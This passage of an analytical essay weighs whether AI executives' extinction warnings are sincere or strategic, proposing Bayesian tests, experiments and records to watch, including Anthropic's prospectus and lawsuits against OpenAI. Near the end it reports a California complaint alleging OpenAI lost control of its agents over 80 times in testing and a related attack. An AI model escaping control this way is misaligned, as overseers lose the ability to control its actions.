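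In the prospectus it published for investors on 26 October, Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risks out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 for SpaceX. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, compares Anthropic's 69,800 words with Meta's 15,600. But the quantum-computing company Quantinuum used 50,400, even though nobody fears that its computers will cause human extinction. American law requires companies to disclose risks to investors, who can sue if an important one is missing, so lawyers have good reason to list every risk they can think of.

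Comparing what a company tells investors with what it tells the public is more useful. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from a close reading of the prospectus that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly, plays down the danger and tries to sound like a normal company. If talk of extinction were mainly a pitch to investors, it should have been most prominent in the prospectus. His reading therefore counts slightly against the sales-pitch theory and fits rather well with the theory that the concern is sincere but distorted by self-interest.

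Nolan, however, called the same risk section perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public. He was comparing Anthropic with other companies, while Mowshowitz was comparing the section with what Anthropic says elsewhere. Mowshowitz also thinks the danger is very great, so a mild sentence about it probably annoys him more than it would most readers. In a fairer test, people would rate how alarming passages from the prospectus and from Amodei's essays are, without knowing the source of each passage.

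Mowshowitz also found that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Amodei wants a law that would slow this process. A company that sincerely wanted a limit for everyone might keep racing until there was one, but so might a company that was fooling itself. Mowshowitz understood from the prospectus that Anthropic would admit evaluators but otherwise wouldn't slow down alone. A month later it delayed its next model and adopted a 14-day wait on its own, so it has gone a little further than he expected.

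Someone who thinks AI will be enormously powerful has a reason both to praise its potential and to warn of its dangers. Even so, switching from praise to warnings is another popular reason for doubting people, and Swoboda and colleagues report that the AI researcher Timnit Gebru questions the credibility of those who do it. The switch would be suspicious only if they praised AI to customers and warned legislators about it in the same week.

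### How much should each piece of evidence count?

Suppose someone thinks a warning is as likely to be sincere as strategic, so the odds of sincerity are 1 to 1. For each new piece of evidence, they should multiply those odds by the chance of seeing it if the speaker is sincere, divided by the chance of seeing it if the warning is a strategy.

If the chance of a public warning before a share sale is 0.9 under both explanations, seeing such a warning doesn't favor either one. The ratio of the two chances is 1, so the odds stay at 1 to 1, however dramatic the warning was or however much money the company raised.

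Now suppose an old private letter shows that the speaker gave the same warning before starting a company. Say the chance of finding such a letter is 0.6 if the speaker is sincere, since many sincere people never write such things down, and only 0.1 if the warning is a strategy, because the speaker had nothing to sell yet. The letter is then six times as likely if the speaker is sincere, so even odds become 6 to 1 for sincerity, or a probability of about 86%. The early statements that Scott Alexander collected are roughly this kind of evidence.

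A second old letter should raise the odds by much less than the first letter's factor of 6, because someone who wrote the first was quite likely to write another, whatever they came to want later.

The calculation also leaves out the third explanation. A person whose concern is now bent by self-interest was just as likely to write the old letter as a person whose concern isn't, so the letter can't separate them. A costly promise might. Suppose the company promises to hold back a model, and then a rival overtakes it. Say the chance that it keeps the promise is 0.8 if its leaders' concern is sincere and unbent, 0.3 if it is bent and 0.1 if the warning is a strategy. Starting with equal chances for all three, the probabilities change as follows:

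| After this evidence | Sincere concern | Bent concern | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public warning before a share sale** | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| **Old private letter as well** | 46% | 46% | 8% |
| **Then the company keeps its promise** | 72% | 27% | 1% |
| **Or the company breaks its promise** | 19% | 67% | 14% |

In this example, the old letter is the main evidence against strategy, while the promise mainly helps distinguish between the two kinds of concern. Strategy remains unlikely even if the promise is broken. People who cite early statements to defend Amodei and people who cite broken promises to attack him could therefore both be right.

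Anthropic's stock-market listing should provide more evidence of the second kind. In *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, McQue (2026) reports that critics think being a public company will test Anthropic's commitment to safety. But according to Mowshowitz, the founders will largely control the company indefinitely through a special class of shares. Its leaders therefore can't easily blame the new shareholders if Anthropic drops a promise.

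None of these odds apply to the effects of the warnings. Suppose a warning has a 50% chance of narrowing debate whether the speaker is sincere or strategic. That chance is still 50% after the old letter turns up. Now suppose the chance is 60% for strategic speakers and 40% for sincere ones. Raising the odds of sincerity from even to 6 to 1 lowers the overall chance only from 50% to about 43%. Even with proof that Amodei is sincere, we would know almost nothing about how his warnings affect a Senate committee.

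### Hoops and smoking guns

Historians and political scientists often have to explain a single decision that nobody can rerun. One method is process tracing, in which a researcher works out what each explanation implies about the steps that led to the decision, then looks for traces of those steps. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera classified these tests in a 1997 guide to research methods, and two are especially useful here.

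A hoop test looks for evidence that should exist if a theory is true. Finding none is strong evidence against the theory, but finding some is only weak evidence for it. One theory is that Sam Altman asked the Senate to require licences in May 2023 in order to shut out competitors. If that was the plan, people at OpenAI should have discussed beforehand which developers would fail to get a licence. If a complete set of emails about his testimony never mentioned competitors, the theory would be hard to defend. If the emails did mention them, the theory would still be possible but not much more likely, because any company asks how a new law will affect its market.

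Finding a smoking gun, by contrast, nearly proves a theory, but failing to find one barely weakens it. For the same theory, a smoking gun might be a message in which an executive admits that licences wouldn't improve safety but recommends them anyway because open-source developers couldn't get them.

The same arithmetic as before explains the difference. Suppose the chance of finding talk of competitors is 0.95 if there was a plan to exclude the public and 0.5 if there wasn't. Finding it roughly doubles the odds of a plan (0.95 divided by 0.5 is 1.9), while not finding it cuts them to a tenth (0.05 divided by 0.5). Suppose the chance of finding the executive's confession is 0.2 if there was a plan and 0.01 if there wasn't. Finding it multiplies the odds by 20, but not finding it multiplies them by only about 0.8, because most people with such a plan wouldn't confess to it in writing.

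In 1969 someone at the cigarette company Brown & Williamson wrote "Doubt is our product" in an internal paper. Nobody has published anything like that from an AI company, but this absence is weaker evidence than it seems, because outsiders have seen so few of the companies' internal papers.

A record of leaders turning down a profitable deal because they feared a catastrophe, and keeping the decision private, would be strong evidence that their warnings are sincere. Alexander reports that Amodei constantly insisted to colleagues at OpenAI that their work was too dangerous to release. That also suggests sincerity, but while it led to arguments with colleagues, nobody has documented that he lost money by it.

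These tests apply to particular people and decisions, so they can't show whether a whole industry is sincere. A critic could also use them to meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for showing regulatory capture.

### How to measure an effect

To find out whether a warning made the public drop an option, researchers would have to compare people who heard the warning with similar people who didn't. Company emails can't show this effect.

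The simplest design is a survey experiment that varies who a warning comes from and what people read about whether governments can stop superintelligence. A comparison group reads nothing. Everyone else reads the same warning about extinction, but half are told that it comes from the head of an AI company and half that it comes from a university scientist. Within each half, a third also read that somebody will build superintelligence whatever governments do, a third read that governments could stop it, and a third read neither statement.

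Participants would then be given a list of policies, from no regulation to a permanent ban, and choose all those they think deserve a serious debate. This tests the critics' complaint more directly than asking how worried people are. If only the groups that read the claim of inevitability choose fewer policies, that claim is the problem, and company leaders could drop it and still warn of extinction. If the number falls further when the speaker runs a company, it matters who gives the warning. If the number rises, the critics are wrong about this audience.

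The experiment would need about 11,000 people in seven groups, slightly more than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for their three studies combined. With roughly 1,570 people in each group, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points between two groups, assuming about half the people choose a policy.

A survey still can't reproduce the competition for time in a newsroom or a committee. Researchers could get closer by giving groups of eight people an hour to plan ten committee hearings on AI, and choosing at random which groups first hear a company leader's warning. A group that adds a hearing on extinction would have to drop one on another topic. Researchers could then count which topics lose hearings, and repeat the exercise a month later to see whether the effect lasts.

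Researchers could also compare real legislatures. Suppose committees in some states hear from the head of an AI company, and the share of their AI debates that concerns present harms falls from 40% to 30%. In states without such testimony, it falls from 42% to 38% over the same months. Something else probably caused a fall of about 4 points in both groups, so the testimony might account for the other 6 points.

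Comparing committees that heard from company leaders with committees that didn't could mislead, because companies send their leaders to states where strict bills are already moving. A fairer comparison would use committees that missed a witness because of a cancelled flight or an illness, since they would otherwise resemble the committees that heard one, but there may be too few of these cases to study. Either comparison could measure only the effect of hearing more from the companies, because every legislator can already read Amodei's essays. The headline experiments have the same weakness.

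The parliamentary speeches that Chueri and Törnberg collected could help without a new experiment. Someone could search them for mentions of extinction and of the race with China, then check whether individual members say less about jobs in the months after they start talking about either. Comparing members with their own past speeches removes permanent differences between members, such as those between a Green member and a former banker, but not the effects of events such as the Hugging Face break-in, which might change what everybody talks about.

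To find out whether companies influence the wording of laws, researchers can search bills for text from company submissions. They split the bills and submissions into short overlapping strings of words, discard stock legal phrases and look for long matches. In 2019 journalists at USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity used a similar method on state legislation. They found more than 10,000 bills over eight years that legislators had copied almost entirely from model bills by outside groups. More than 2,100 of those became law.

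For AI laws, researchers would also have to check that the company's text came first and that the company and the law's drafters hadn't both copied from another source, such as the EU's code of practice. The method would miss much of lobbyists' influence, because they often want text removed. For example, when New York's governor and legislators cut the RAISE Act's fines by nine tenths, the change left no company text to match. Successive drafts would show the cut, but only letters or meeting notes could show who asked for it. Even a perfect match would be evidence of lobbying in general. To show that the extinction warnings made the difference, a researcher would need a legislator who gave them as the reason for accepting the text.

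Unintended narrowing is the hardest of the four explanations to establish, because there is no plan to discover. The best evidence for it would be an experiment in which sincere warnings made people stop considering certain options, and legislative records in which the same options disappeared soon after warnings. A search of company papers would also have to find no plan.

### Which records may become public

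Companies and lobbying firms file public disclosures of their US lobbying every quarter. These list how much a company spent, which bills it lobbied on and which parts of government it contacted, but filers don't have to disclose whether the company supported or opposed a bill. A report could therefore show that Anthropic lobbied on the FRONTIER Act without showing what it asked for. The reports for the last quarter of 2026, which cover the weeks after Amodei's five-part proposal, are due in January.

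The share-sale filings may contain more than journalists have reported. Anthropic filed its first draft confidentially around the start of June, and American rules require companies to publish such drafts before they market the shares. Researchers can compare the June draft with the October prospectus, which came after Amodei's call for pacing. If Anthropic played down existential risk to investors while Amodei was stressing it in public, that would be evidence of bent concern. The regulator usually publishes its letters to the company about the drafts later, and these could appear from about mid-December.

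Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that Anthropic also told investors in the prospectus that its position on safety might bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Anthropic gave up nothing by writing that, so its later conduct and results will be more informative. Its future quarterly reports should show whether backlash lost it contracts, and its public statements will show whether it warned less afterwards.

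Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI has probably produced most of the evidence it will. Musk accused Altman and others of abandoning the company's founding purpose for profit. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) puts the claim at $150 billion. In May 2026 the jury found that he had sued too late, so the verdict doesn't settle whether the accusation was true. The judge had also ruled that existential risk was outside the scope of the trial. Still, the case made private messages from OpenAI's early years public. Lawyers chose those messages to help one side or the other, so they are probably more dramatic than the company's typical email in 2015.

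*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state sued in San Francisco on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, and says the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations yet.

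The state's lawyers point out that OpenAI has warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, which helps them argue that the company should have foreseen the Hugging Face attack. Warning of a danger can therefore make a company easier to sue when the harm occurs, and a careful strategist would have counted that as a reason to keep quiet.

The lawyers also argue that OpenAI's "self-serving statements" about the attack, along with press reports, have called up "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI. They say OpenAI simply used a badly secured environment to test models it knew were dangerous. If they are right, the language of catastrophe hides ordinary negligence. OpenAI's staff must have discussed how to describe the attack, and documents from those discussions could test the claim. Drafts in which somebody replaced "we misconfigured the network" with something about the unpredictability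 of advanced AI would support the state, while drafts in which engineers were plainly baffled would support OpenAI.

The state says OpenAI has so far answered its subpoenas with only public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. A lawsuit gives the state more power to get documents, but a judge may let OpenAI keep many of them confidential unless they come up at trial, and a settlement could end the case before then. A settlement can also make documents public, as happened in the 1990s when state lawsuits ended with the tobacco companies releasing millions of pages of internal documents.

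The Federal Trade Commission has asked for some of the most relevant documents. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported on 15 October that the agency was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Eleven days later, on the day Anthropic published its prospectus, the agency demanded testimony from the company's executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reported that each company received 50 pages of demands, covering security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. The marketing materials would directly test the theory that the warnings are a sales pitch, because they should show whether sales staff ever used AI's dangers to sell the product.

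Individuals at other AI companies have also received demands for testimony, and the agency says it will send investigative demands to more organisations. But the Trump administration has a quarrel with Anthropic, so outsiders should be wary of any selection of documents officials release. The agency must generally keep what it collects confidential, though it can use the material in court or give it to Congress. If the inquiry ends without a case, the public may never see the marketing materials.
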